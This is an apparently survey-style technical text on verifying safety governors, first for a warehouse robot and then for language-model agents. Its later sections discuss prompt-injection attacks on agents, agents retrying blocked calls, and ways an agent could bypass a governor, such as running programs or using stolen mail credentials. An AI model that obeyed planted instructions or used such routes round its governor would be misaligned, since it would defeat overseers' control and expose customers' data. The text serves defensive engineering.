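A barrier function B gives each state a number, which is at most zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. In every state there must be an action that doesn't increase B. A machine that starts where B is at most zero and always takes such an action then never reaches an unsafe state.

For the robot approaching a crate, B can be the braking distance minus the gap, or v²/4 − g. At 2 metres a second and a gap of 1.2 metres, B is −0.2. After a quarter of a second of braking, the speed is 1.5 and the gap 0.7625, so B is still −0.2. If the robot keeps its speed for that quarter second instead, B rises to 0.3, so the governor blocks the move. The engineers can prove with a few lines of algebra that braking never increases B.

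In *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, Anand and Kolathaya (2025) try to certify safety from camera images. They compress the images with a ready-made encoder and train a network to predict the next latent state, using 50,000 transitions. They then train a barrier function, B, and a controller together on about 250 runs. Training adds a penalty whenever B is positive for a safe sample, B is negative for an unsafe sample, or the controller's action increases B.

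A penalty of zero would show that the conditions hold at the samples, but the safety argument works only if they hold everywhere. Each latent state is a 16-by-16 grid of image patches with 384 numbers per patch, and no sample can cover a space that large. Anand and Kolathaya also check the last condition against the predicted next state, so even a complete proof would apply only to the world model, not the real system, unless someone bounded the model's error. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car with one obstacle, and show examples in which the controller behaves safely. They state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee, despite the word "certification" in their title.

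### A governor that scores a robot arm's tasks

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, put a neural network and an explicit rule into one governor. Before a robot arm begins a task, a language model reads a written description of it and estimates the probability p that the task is ethically unsafe. The model learned this from everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor then calculates a risk score

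R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v,

where m is the larger of p and 1 − p, and v is the variance of those two numbers. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The second term is supposed to make the governor more conservative when the network's prediction is uncertain, but it can't do this when there are only two classes. R then rises steadily with p, so any threshold on R has the same effect as some threshold on p alone. The third term counteracts the second, since the variance is largest when the prediction is most certain.

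| Claim in the paper | Support for it |
|---|---|
| The arm moves to a safe position whenever the score reaches the threshold | Follows directly from the rule, and a model checker could confirm it for the code |
| The governor satisfies derived "formal compliance conditions" | The paper contains no theorem or proof of such conditions |
| The network distinguishes acceptable from sensitive tasks | Tested on 2,782 descriptions, with 73% correct |
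| The governor makes the arm safer at little cost in efficiency | Simulated task descriptions, without figures for an arm that has no governor |

The network missed 419 of the 1,285 sensitive descriptions, or about a third. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also stop more harmless tasks, 22 per cent of which the network already misclassified. During training, its error on the training examples fell from 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on other examples rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The researchers recognise this as overfitting, meaning that the network had memorised its examples instead of learning what they had in common. They nevertheless describe it as consistent with a conservative filter, even though a conservative filter would miss few sensitive descriptions.

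The explicit rule is the part that engineers can verify, but the arm's safety depends almost entirely on p. The governor takes only the task description as input and does not observe the room. In the warehouse, "carry the crate to bay 4" would get one score for the whole trip, even if someone stepped into the aisle on the way. The governor would therefore need the ordinary physical safety controls that the researchers intend it to work alongside.

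## Checking the model during operation and falling back

A world model that was accurate in testing can become wrong later, for example when brake pads wear down or a floor is wet from mopping. A runtime monitor is a program that compares the robot's observations with the assumptions in the safety argument and raises an alarm if they conflict. The governor can then hand control to the fallback.

To monitor an assumption, engineers have to express it as a condition on measurements. For example, "the brakes are in good order" is too vague to monitor, but the robot can use its wheel sensors to check whether a quarter of a second of braking reduced its speed by at least 0.5 metres a second.

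| Assumption | Test during operation | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Braking slows the robot by at least 2 metres per second squared | The speed falls by at least 0.5 metres a second in each braking cycle | Brakes that have worn out since the robot last used them |
| Nobody runs faster than 3 metres a second | A tracked person moves at most 0.75 metres between two reports | A runner who is still behind a shelf |
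| The scanner reports four times a second | A timer receives a report every quarter of a second | Punctual reports with wrong contents |
| Only the governor sends commands to the motors | The wheels do what the last command required | A technician's tablet that hasn't sent anything yet |

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, give an example like the one in the third row. If a sensor should deliver 20 updates a second and delivers only 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. They add that wrong data arriving at the right rate is often harder to recognise.

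### Deriving the tests from the proof

An engineer who writes such tests by hand may forget an assumption. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the tests from the model used in the proof. It is part of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for machines whose software acts at separate moments while their position and speed change continuously.

For the warehouse robot approaching a crate, let g be the gap in metres and v the speed. The model repeats two steps.

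1. The controller chooses "brake", or it chooses "go on" if g > v/4 + v²/4.
2. For up to a quarter of a second, the gap shrinks at the rate v. Under "brake", the speed falls by at least 2 metres per second squared until the robot stands still. Under "go on", it stays the same.

The engineers prove

g > v²/4 → [(controller; motion)*] g > 0.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the condition after them holds however the program inside them runs. The proof shows that g > v²/4 always remains true. When the robot brakes at a rate b of at least 2, v²/4 falls at the rate bv/2. This is at least as fast as the gap shrinks, so g stays larger than v²/4. "Go on" shortens the gap by at most v/4 metres, and the controller's condition includes a margin for this. The result covers every speed and gap, and journeys of any length.

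ModelPlex then produces two conditions. The controller monitor checks before a command takes effect that the model's controller could have chosen it. The model monitor checks afterwards whether one repetition of the model could have led from the measurements g and v to the next ones, g⁺ and v⁺. ModelPlex uses the rules of the logic to turn both into plain arithmetic, so the robot doesn't have to solve differential equations while driving. If the robot has braked for t seconds and is still moving, the parts of the model monitor that matter for safety are

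v⁺ ≤ v − 2t and g⁺ ≥ g − vt + t².

Suppose the robot begins to brake at 2 metres a second with a gap of 1.2 metres. After a quarter of a second, the model allows a speed of at most 1.5 metres a second and a gap of at least 0.76 metres. If the brakes are worn and slow the robot at only 1.2 metres per second squared, the robot measures a speed of 1.7 metres a second and a gap of 0.74 metres. Both values are outside the model's limits, so the monitor raises an alarm.

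### Justified Speculative Control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses both monitors to restrict a controller while it learns by trial and error. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the last transition fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits; otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer call the method Justified Speculative Control, because a proof based on a wrong model no longer justifies restricting the learner.

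Their theorem guarantees that every state the learner reaches is safe, provided the model allows for whatever happens after the learner takes an action the proved controller could choose. Under that assumption the model monitor never fails, so the theorem doesn't cover what the algorithm does when the monitor fails. Once the model no longer fits, the theorem guarantees nothing, even if later transitions fit the model again and the restriction resumes, because by then the machine may be in a state from which it can't avoid a collision.

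Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they tried the learned controllers from 12,848 starting states in which a collision was avoidable. The restricted learner crashed from none, while an unrestricted learner crashed from 10,492. But the restricted learner fell too far behind the car in front from 12,375 states and followed it steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for the unrestricted learner. Fulton and Platzer write that their method falls behind less often, but their table shows it falling behind more often.

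In another experiment, the distance between the cars changed at random by two units with a probability of 5 per cent, which the model didn't allow for. The restricted learner then crashed from between three and seven starting states, depending on the length of training. Rewarding it for returning to situations that fit the model helped a little. When the probability of a disturbance was 50 per cent, the reward reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. These are encouraging results from a small simulation, but the warehouse engineers should replace "choose any action" with the fallback.

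### Starting with several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The learner may take an action only if every remaining candidate permits it. After each step, the algorithm discards the candidates that don't fit what happened.

Suppose one candidate assumes the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, as on a dry floor, and another assumes 1, as on a wet floor. When the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, the dry candidate permits "go on" if the gap is more than 1.5 metres, but the wet candidate requires more than 2.5, so the robot must initially use the 2.5-metre limit. The first time it brakes, its speed drops by 0.5 metres per second in one cycle. The wet candidate predicted a drop of only 0.25, so the algorithm discards that candidate, and the limit at this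 speed becomes 1.5 metres.

If one of the original candidate models is accurate, the algorithm provably never discards it and every state is safe. A further theorem covers a version that deliberately tries informative actions. In that version, the probability that a wrong candidate survives tends to zero, as long as every state offers an action that is safe according to every candidate and would expose the wrong one.

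If none of the candidates is accurate, the safety theorem guarantees nothing, even while some of them still fit every observation. Once the published algorithm has discarded every candidate, it permits every action, because a condition on all remaining candidates is automatically true when none remain. This could happen to the warehouse robot at the first puddle, where the dry candidate fails after the algorithm has already discarded the wet one. Neither was accurate for a floor with both dry and wet places. A variant restores all the candidates at the start of each subtask, but the robot can reach a puddle partway through one.

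Engineers can produce candidate models with what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates, which change the model, the controller and the proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the motion and enlarges the controller's safety margin to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. In a car-following test where an unknown factor multiplied the acceleration, the new method had no crashes during 1,000 training episodes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204.

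### A neural car controller on a simulated highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies these methods to a published case study. A neural network drives a car in the highway-env simulator and selects in each cycle whether to brake, idle or accelerate.

They first proved a property of two cars in a single lane. The other car may do anything within its limits of speed and acceleration. The controlled car reacts within a fixed time and can always brake or accelerate at some minimum rate. If the controlled car starts behind the other car and could stop in time even if that car braked as hard as possible, the two never collide, no matter how long they drive. A matching theorem covers a controlled car that starts ahead. Both theorems hold for any values of the parameters.

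ModelPlex turned this model into a controller monitor for the network. Behind another car, the monitor's condition always permits braking, but permits the other two actions only if the car could still stop after one more cycle. Prebet and colleagues used this condition in two ways. A monitor replaced every unsafe choice with the fallback, while a shield selected the permitted action that the network rated highest. They ran 1,000 simulations of each combination. The table includes results from their conference talk for the simulator's usual driver.

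| Car in front | Result | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's usual driver | Runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Makes an emergency stop | Runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The network seemed to need no governor with the usual driver. Prebet and colleagues then searched the network for unsafe choices with NCubeV, a verifier that can handle the nonlinear braking condition. NCubeV found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. Simulations from these regions led to 538 crashes with the usual driver, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

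A smaller network trained with front cars that often braked hard had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes with the usual driver and 8,713 with a braking one.

Much of the trouble came from differences between the specification that Prebet and colleagues had modelled and the simulator in which the networks learned.

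| | Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" | Slows any moving car | Lowers a target speed, which can make the car speed up |
| Front car | May brake hard at any time | Hardly ever brakes hard |
| Motion | Continuous | Advances in separate time steps |
| Starting positions | All those from which the car can still stop | Apparently a small part of them |

For example, if a car travels at 10 metres a second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, so the car still accelerates. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained their own networks before obtaining the results above.

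The simulator's time steps caused crashes that the proof rules out. In 181 of the 4,852 crashes and 40 of the 8,713, the car would have crashed in the simulator even if it had made an emergency stop. These crashes disappeared with finer steps. For example, a car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after 40 metres, but a simulator that moves it every tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, gives 41.

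The model monitor detected the mismatch so often that it would have switched off the shield in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced it with a weaker check that the car could still stop from its current state, and they loosened that check's speed limits. Their monitor was also a Python version without the verified compilation that the original tool provides. The theorem therefore covers only the specification, and the zeros in the table are test results from a simulator that doesn't match the proved model.

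### An alarm follows the mismatch

The warehouse robot with worn brakes hits the crate even though its monitor works correctly. When the alarm comes, the robot is 0.74 metres from the crate and needs another 1.2 metres to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm changes nothing, and it hits the crate at about 1.1 metres a second.

A model monitor can only test a transition that has already occurred. With a delay of d seconds before braking begins and a braking rate of u, the robot stops within D metres if

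vd + v²/(2u) ≤ D.

The Safe-ROS governor orders its robot to stop at a distance of 5 centimetres. For that distance, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the highest permissible speed is about 0.29 metres per second.

| Delay (seconds) | Highest speed for stopping within 5 cm (metres a second) | Highest speed for stopping within 1 m (metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
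| 0 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.24 |

The delay includes the wait for the next measurement, the calculation and the response of the brakes. At short distances, it affects the permissible speed more than the braking rate does. At 5 centimetres, halving the delay from 0.5 to 0.25 seconds raises the permissible speed by about 80 per cent, while doubling the braking rate raises it by less than 5 per cent.

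A wrong probability takes much longer to detect. If the model gives each person a 10 per cent chance of stepping out, one person stepping out doesn't contradict it. If 10 out of 30 people step out, the model is probably wrong, because if it were right, the chance of 10 or more doing so would be about 1 in 2,200. But by then the robot has used the wrong model around 30 people.

Engineers can arrange for some mismatches to occur where they do no harm. The warehouse robot could test its brakes in an empty bay at the start of each shift and record the margin by which it passes. If the measured braking rate falls from 2.6 to 2.1 over several months, the robot still passes every test, but the trend shows that the brakes need attention. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, similarly proposes comparing the safety margins seen in training with those seen in operation, to detect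 changed conditions before the machine becomes unsafe.

### What engineers must prove about the fallback

The time the monitor takes to detect a problem adds to the delay before fallback braking begins, so the governor must allow for it in the distance it keeps free, even when nothing seems wrong.

The fallback also has to be safe from every state in which it may take over, including states that a violated assumption can produce. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a violation the system should survive. Suppose they want the robot to stop in time even if its brakes provide only 1.2 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second, it then needs 1.67 metres to stop instead of 1. The governor must keep the longer distance free from the start, because nobody knows that the brakes are worn until the robot uses them. If the governor hasn't kept enough distance, a monitor can't restore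 it, but it can take the robot out of service before the next encounter.

The fallback's program and its safety proof must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. Recovery-based shields with Gaussian processes don't meet this condition because they use the same learned model to predict both the proposed action and the way back to safety. Braking needs no world model, but the proof that the robot stops in time still assumes a braking rate.

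A separate emergency brake can remove this dependence for some faults. If it raises the braking rate to 2.5 metres per second squared within 0.05 seconds of the alarm, the robot with worn brakes stops in 0.62 metres, within the 0.74 metres remaining. On a wet floor, a second brake on the same wheels doesn't help, because both brakes depend on the grip of the tyres.

### When stopping is dangerous

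A car that brakes in front of a faster one may cause the collision that braking was meant to prevent. The fallback of Prebet and colleagues therefore brakes if the controlled car is behind the other car and accelerates if it is ahead. If one car is close in front and another is close behind, braking would increase the danger from the car behind, and accelerating would increase the danger from the car in front. The theorems cover only one other car, so they don't establish what the fallback should do in that case.

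Fisher and colleagues describe a series of fallbacks for an uncrewed aircraft that has to report its status to the ground once a second. When its antenna fails, the decision program first checks whether the aircraft can still transmit, then whether it can compensate for the fault in some other way. The aircraft makes an emergency landing only if neither is possible.

The warehouse robot may likewise have to clear a fire exit before it stops. The engineers could add a second fallback that drives the robot to the nearest bay at walking pace. This fallback would depend on the steering, scanner and map, so the governor could use it after an alarm about the crate sensor but not after one about the scanner. The engineers would have to prove the same three things about this fallback as about braking.

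### False alarms

Fulton and Platzer note that ModelPlex monitors can be stricter than the model, depending on how the derivation simplifies the conditions. Such a monitor may reject a safe transition, but it never accepts one that the proof doesn't cover.

Measurement errors cause false alarms too. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by 0.02 metres a second. The measured fall in speed can then be 0.04 too small, so good brakes may produce a reading of 0.46 instead of 0.5. If the engineers lower the threshold to 0.46 to avoid false alarms, brakes that actually reduce the speed by only 0.42, a deceleration of 1.68 metres per second squared, can pass. The engineers must use this deceleration in the proof, which increases the 
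braking distance to 1.19 metres for a starting speed of 2 metres a second.

Another remedy is to stop the robot only after two rejections in a row. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1 in 10,000 transitions, stopping at every rejection causes about 12 unnecessary stops in a shift of 115,200 decisions. Waiting for a second rejection reduces this to about one every 870 shifts, if the errors are independent. But at full speed, the robot travels another half a metre during the extra cycle.

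The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In the warehouse, an unnecessary stop wastes a few seconds. Under Justified Speculative Control, a false alarm removes a restriction that was still valid and allows the learner to take a dangerous action.

In the aircraft example, the monitor may raise a false alarm because of an invalid inference. The model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. When the monitor receives a report that the antenna isn't working, it infers that the aircraft can't send, but the antenna may only have stopped receiving. Fisher and colleagues leave the decision program to detect this after the alarm.

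### Revising the description of an action

After a confirmed fault, the robot could continue with a corrected model. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for BDI agents. Each action has a description of the conditions it requires and the effects it should have, and the agent compares the expected effects with the observed ones. An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it fails, and becomes "deprecated" after repeated failures.

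The agent then looks for existing actions that achieve the same effect. If it finds none, it learns a new description from experience. A planning program repairs the agent's plans, and the model checker AJPF can verify them again. In one example, a Mars rover finds its usual route blocked and takes a detour. If the detour needs more time or energy than the description allows, the rover learns new limits.

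Stringer and colleagues had planned this work but not yet built it. Their plan assumes that all the reports the agent receives are correct. Their draft algorithm also compares an action's expected final effects with the observed ones while the action is still in progress, so it would mark a drive to a waypoint as failed before the rover arrived. An implementation would need separate expectations for each stage of the action. For machines such as drones, where learning from failure isn't safe, Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop.

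The warehouse robot might lower its assumed minimum braking deceleration from 2 to 1.2 metres per second squared. If the engineers have proved their theorem for any braking rate, as Prebet and colleagues did, they can use the new number without a new proof. The lower rate shrinks W, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe, and the robot may already be outside it. The robot should therefore change the assumption only while standing still.

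After three weak stops, the next one could be weaker still, so the new figure needs a margin and further tests. The engineers can let the robot lower the figure by itself, since a lower figure only makes the governor stricter. Raising it again should require a brake inspection.

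## Governors for language-model agents

The company that owns the warehouse also uses a language model, a neural network that produces text, to deal with customers' emails. Software turns such a model into an agent by letting it call tools, which are programs that look up an order, issue a refund or send a message. The model writes a structured call such as

`send_email(to="anna@example.com", body="Your crate left on Monday.")`

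and the software runs it. A governor can check the call before it runs.

This governor's task is in one respect easier than that of the robot's governor, because a call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, so a program can read exactly what the agent proposes. A rule such as "no refund above 100 pounds" needs no sensor and no world model. But the consequences of a call depend on what people and other software do next, and nobody has an equation to predict that, as engineers do for braking. Many arguments also contain ordinary text, whose meaning a simple program can't determine.

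### An exact condition and a judged one

Suppose the agent must not send customer data outside the company:

G((send ∧ outside recipient) → ¬customer data).

A program can check the condition "outside recipient" exactly by comparing everything after the last @ in each address with the company's domain, example.com. Engineers can prove that this comparison is correct for every possible address. The proof still assumes that mail to an internal address stays inside the company, which is false if a mailing list forwards it outside.

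Whether a message contains customer data is a matter of judgement. A program can search for order numbers, but "the woman in Leeds who returned the wheelchair" may identify somebody without one. The engineers could use a second language model to classify each message, then prove that no message leaves the company unless the model classifies it as clean. If the classifier misses 50 of every 1,000 messages that contain customer data, those 50 go out even though the proof is correct.

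Repeated attempts make this worse, just as a large number of unsafe paths did for the robot, and agents do retry. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), an agent made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different forbidden actions when the governor gave no reason for its refusals. An exact condition gives the same result however often the agent retries an action.

The engineers can therefore replace the judged condition with a stricter exact one. Once the agent has opened a customer's record, it may send outside mail only to the address in that record. Once it has opened two records, it may send no outside mail without a person's approval. This blocks many harmless messages, but it works as a conservative predictor if the governor's history shows every way customer data can reach the agent.

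This requirement is hard to meet because data may also arrive in a forwarded email or another agent's summary. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can follow data through any number of such steps and from one agent to another. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checked recorded runs from two security benchmarks and found that the contents of the records mattered as much as the expressiveness of the rule language. For example, a rule about a text's origin can't work if the log doesn't show where the text came from.

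### Rules that run before each call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for rules, each with a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, to carry out a prepared action, or to let the language model reconsider its plan. Letting the model reconsider returns the decision to the model, which the governor was supposed to check.

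An AgentSpec rule takes effect only if all its conditions are true. A call that matches no rule goes ahead, so AgentSpec permits whatever its users failed to anticipate. The evidence for AgentSpec comes from tests, because Wang and colleagues prove nothing about the rules or the program that applies them.

In one test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent risky programming tasks and wrote the rules by hand. Their table shows that the rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 programs, or 79 per cent. They claim over 90 per cent, which matches the table if one excludes two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. Programs are hard to check because, although the call to the "run Python" tool has a precise form, its argument can be any program. The rules look for patterns in the source code, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the flow of data would be more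 accurate.

Hand-written rules prevented a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the rules' conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. For the household robot, they report 95.56 per cent precision and 70.96 per cent recall. They describe precision as the share of risky cases blocked, but that share is usually called recall, so the rules may have missed about 29 per cent of risky cases. One generated rule prevented spills by banning all pouring, including watering a plant.

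### When a language model supplies the rules or the facts

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents, translate them into temporal logic and revise any that are vague. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent finds the relevant rules and assigns "true" or "false" to each of their conditions. To do this, it searches the agent's history, asks a model yes-or-no questions or calls content-moderation services. A program then formally checks whether each rule holds for those values. If the model wrongly answers that no customer data is involved, the result is useless even though the check itself is valid.

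The final decision doesn't follow from the formal check either. Every rule has a weight w that ShieldAgent learns from examples, and the governor compares a score for acting with a score for not acting. Suppose that the email breaks one rule and the two options are otherwise equal. If the scores add up to 1, they are

acting: 1/(1 + eʷ), not acting: eʷ/(1 + eʷ).

With a weight of 0.2, the two values are 0.45 and 0.55, so a governor that tolerates a difference of 0.15 permits an email that breaks the rule. With a weight of 3, the difference is 0.91 and the governor blocks the email. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms. Weighting the rules is sensible for a classifier, but it gives up the guarantee that a stated rule always holds.

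On its developers' own benchmark of web agents under attack, ShieldAgent judged 90.4 per cent of cases correctly when the attack altered the agent's memory and 91.7 per cent when it altered the web page. GPT-4o with the same policy in its prompt reached 73.3 and 75.8 per cent. When ShieldAgent supervised a working agent on the software platform GitLab, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent.

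In *VeriGuard* (2025), Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues add a proof about code. A language model turns a request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a Python function and a set of constraints. It then clarifies ambiguities and tests the function. Finally, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove

{precondition} policy function {postcondition},

which means that if the precondition holds when the function starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the constraints. The loop also stops after a set number of attempts, so anyone who relies on such a function should ask whether it ever passed.

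The same model wrote the function and the constraints, so both may rest on the same misunderstanding. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say a person has to check the constraints. During operation, a language model also reads the agent's inputs and outputs and extracts the function's arguments. Their instructions forbid ordinary string operations for this step, so even the recipient's address, which a program could copy exactly from the call, passes through a language model before the verified code compares it.

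With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks in a security benchmark succeeded in 51.9 per cent of cases without a defence and in none with VeriGuard. A language model that judged each action against the policy also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 63.3 per cent under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the proof stopped an attack, although a proof could still matter for inputs outside the benchmark.

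### Proofs about the program that decides

LeanGuard, the governor of Sankar and colleagues, keeps language models out of the decision. Its policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The governor permits a call if and only if

(some permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs).

A call that nobody anticipated has no permit, so the governor blocks it. Missing or malformed data counts as an error, which also blocks the call. The rules can refer to past events, for instance by requiring that the customer confirmed this exact exchange and that the agent hasn't already used the confirmation. An agent can't meet that requirement by claiming that the customer agreed, because the facts come from the company's database and the governor's log.

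Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every policy and history, the program's decision agrees with the policy's logical meaning. The proof covers all histories at once, so it avoids the state explosion that stopped some AJPF checks. The proof doesn't establish that the policy is right. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

The test used five small and medium-sized Qwen models as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without the governor, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, compared with none when it was in place. Task success was 72.7 per cent without the governor, 68.9 per cent when it only refused calls, and 70.9 per cent when it also explained which rule each call had broken.

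In a second benchmark, outsiders tried to give the agents harmful instructions. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the researchers had not allowed them to change data. The telephone company is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks rarely need such changes. There, the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 per cent.

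One fact in the customer-service tests, whether the user had consented, came from a separate language model that simulated the confirmation screen. This model sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, and the verified program then made a decision that was correct given the false record.

The table applies the email rule to these four designs.

| System | Is the recipient outside the company? | Does the text contain customer data? | What the proof covers |
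|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Code compares the address | Code searches the text | There is no proof |
| ShieldAgent | A model or another tool assigns "true" or "false" | A model or another tool assigns "true" or "false" | Whether each rule holds for the assigned values |
| VeriGuard | A model extracts the address and code compares it | A model supplies the answer | The code meets its constraints |
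| LeanGuard | Code compares the address | Code looks for a recorded approval of the text | The decision follows the policy |

Other systems divide decisions differently between code and a language model. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into rules, checks the rules before use, and then decides within microseconds without a language model. It takes facts from tool results and users' messages, never from the agent's own claims, though users' messages can also be false. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences of calls by exact patterns and separately marks the conditions that a language model has to judge, so a reviewer can list those conditions and ask for an error rate for each. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model judges the whole conversation and code filters its output. The code can reject malformed answers, such as those that refer to nonexistent workflow steps, but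 it can't detect a well-formed answer that is wrong.

*Tether* (2026) looks for mistakes in the policy itself. Engineers name a bad state, such as "customer data has left the company", and the system tries to prove that no sequence of permitted calls, however long, reaches it. A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the model. If the policy does permit a sequence that reaches the bad state, the search may return that sequence instead.

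### A Markov chain learned from past runs

A rule that checks only the current call may intervene too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), apparently a later version of Pro2Guard, estimates how likely a run is to stay safe. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no conditions, so n conditions give at most 2ⁿ abstract states. It then counts the transitions between states in recorded runs to build a Markov chain, which gives fixed probabilities for the next state without distinguishing between actions. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes if the current state's probability is below a threshold.

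For the email agent, the chain might look like this:

| State | Next state | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| No record open | Record open (0.5) or finished (0.5) | 0.99 |
| Record open | Outside email drafted (0.1) or finished (0.9) | 0.98 |
| Record open, outside email drafted | Data sent outside (0.2) or finished (0.8) | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the draft appears, before the email leaves.

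The quality of the prediction depends on the conditions that define the states. The third state includes both a draft to a courier who needs a delivery address and a draft to a stranger who asked for one, and the chain gives both a risk of 0.2. The chain also leaves out whether the agent has just read an email with planted instructions. Somebody also has to decide which messages in the recorded runs contained customer data, and any mistakes cause errors in the counts.

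The researchers add one imaginary observation to the count for every transition that the engineers consider possible. If a state occurred 30 times and has three possible successors, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1/33, or 3 per cent. This keeps the monitor from assigning zero probability to a danger that has not been observed, but the 3 per cent comes from the formula rather than from the agent's observed behaviour.

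Their theorem is a PAC guarantee that the chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. For an ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Driving would need far too many, so for driving they use the plain counts, which treat unobserved transitions as impossible and need 185 to 1,016 runs. All their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, which they state is too few for the guarantee. An ε of 0.1 is also coarse, since a predicted 99 per cent chance of staying safe would be compatible with a true chance of 89 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the abstract state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

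Changing the agent undermines this chain more than it would a shield built from an MDP. An MDP describes how the environment responds to each action, so it can remain valid when engineers replace the controller. This chain combines the agent's behaviour with that of its environment, so a new language model, a reworded prompt, an extra tool or a different kind of task can change every probability in it. The researchers collect the runs before deployment, don't update the chain afterwards, and report no test with a changed agent. The recorded runs also don't reflect how the monitor's warnings change the agent's behaviour. Engineers should collect new runs after each change to the agent and treat the old guarantee as void until then.

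In the household tests, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6 per cent of runs without the monitor. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but also reduced completed tasks from 59.4 to 10.4 per cent. Warning the agent instead left 14.1 per cent of runs unsafe and 47.7 per cent of tasks completed.

In the driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, but it raised them on 75 per cent of safe runs at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7. At 0.3, its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would come too late to help. The monitor can still help engineers notice risky runs early, but it shouldn't replace an exact rule.

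### Every action must pass through the governor

Sankar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every call with consequences goes through their governor, just as the robot's motors must receive only commands its governor has permitted. A warning doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can ignore it. When Miculicich and colleagues only told the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, but none did when they also blocked the call.

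A language-model agent may have more ways to bypass a governor than a warehouse robot. If it can run programs, one permitted call may start a program that sends an email by itself. If it knows the mail server's password, it can send email without the email tool. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 confirms that agents have acted outside their intended confines. Engineers should therefore keep passwords and keys in the governor, make the tools refuse calls from anywhere else, and close every other network connection. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it can't determine their effects.

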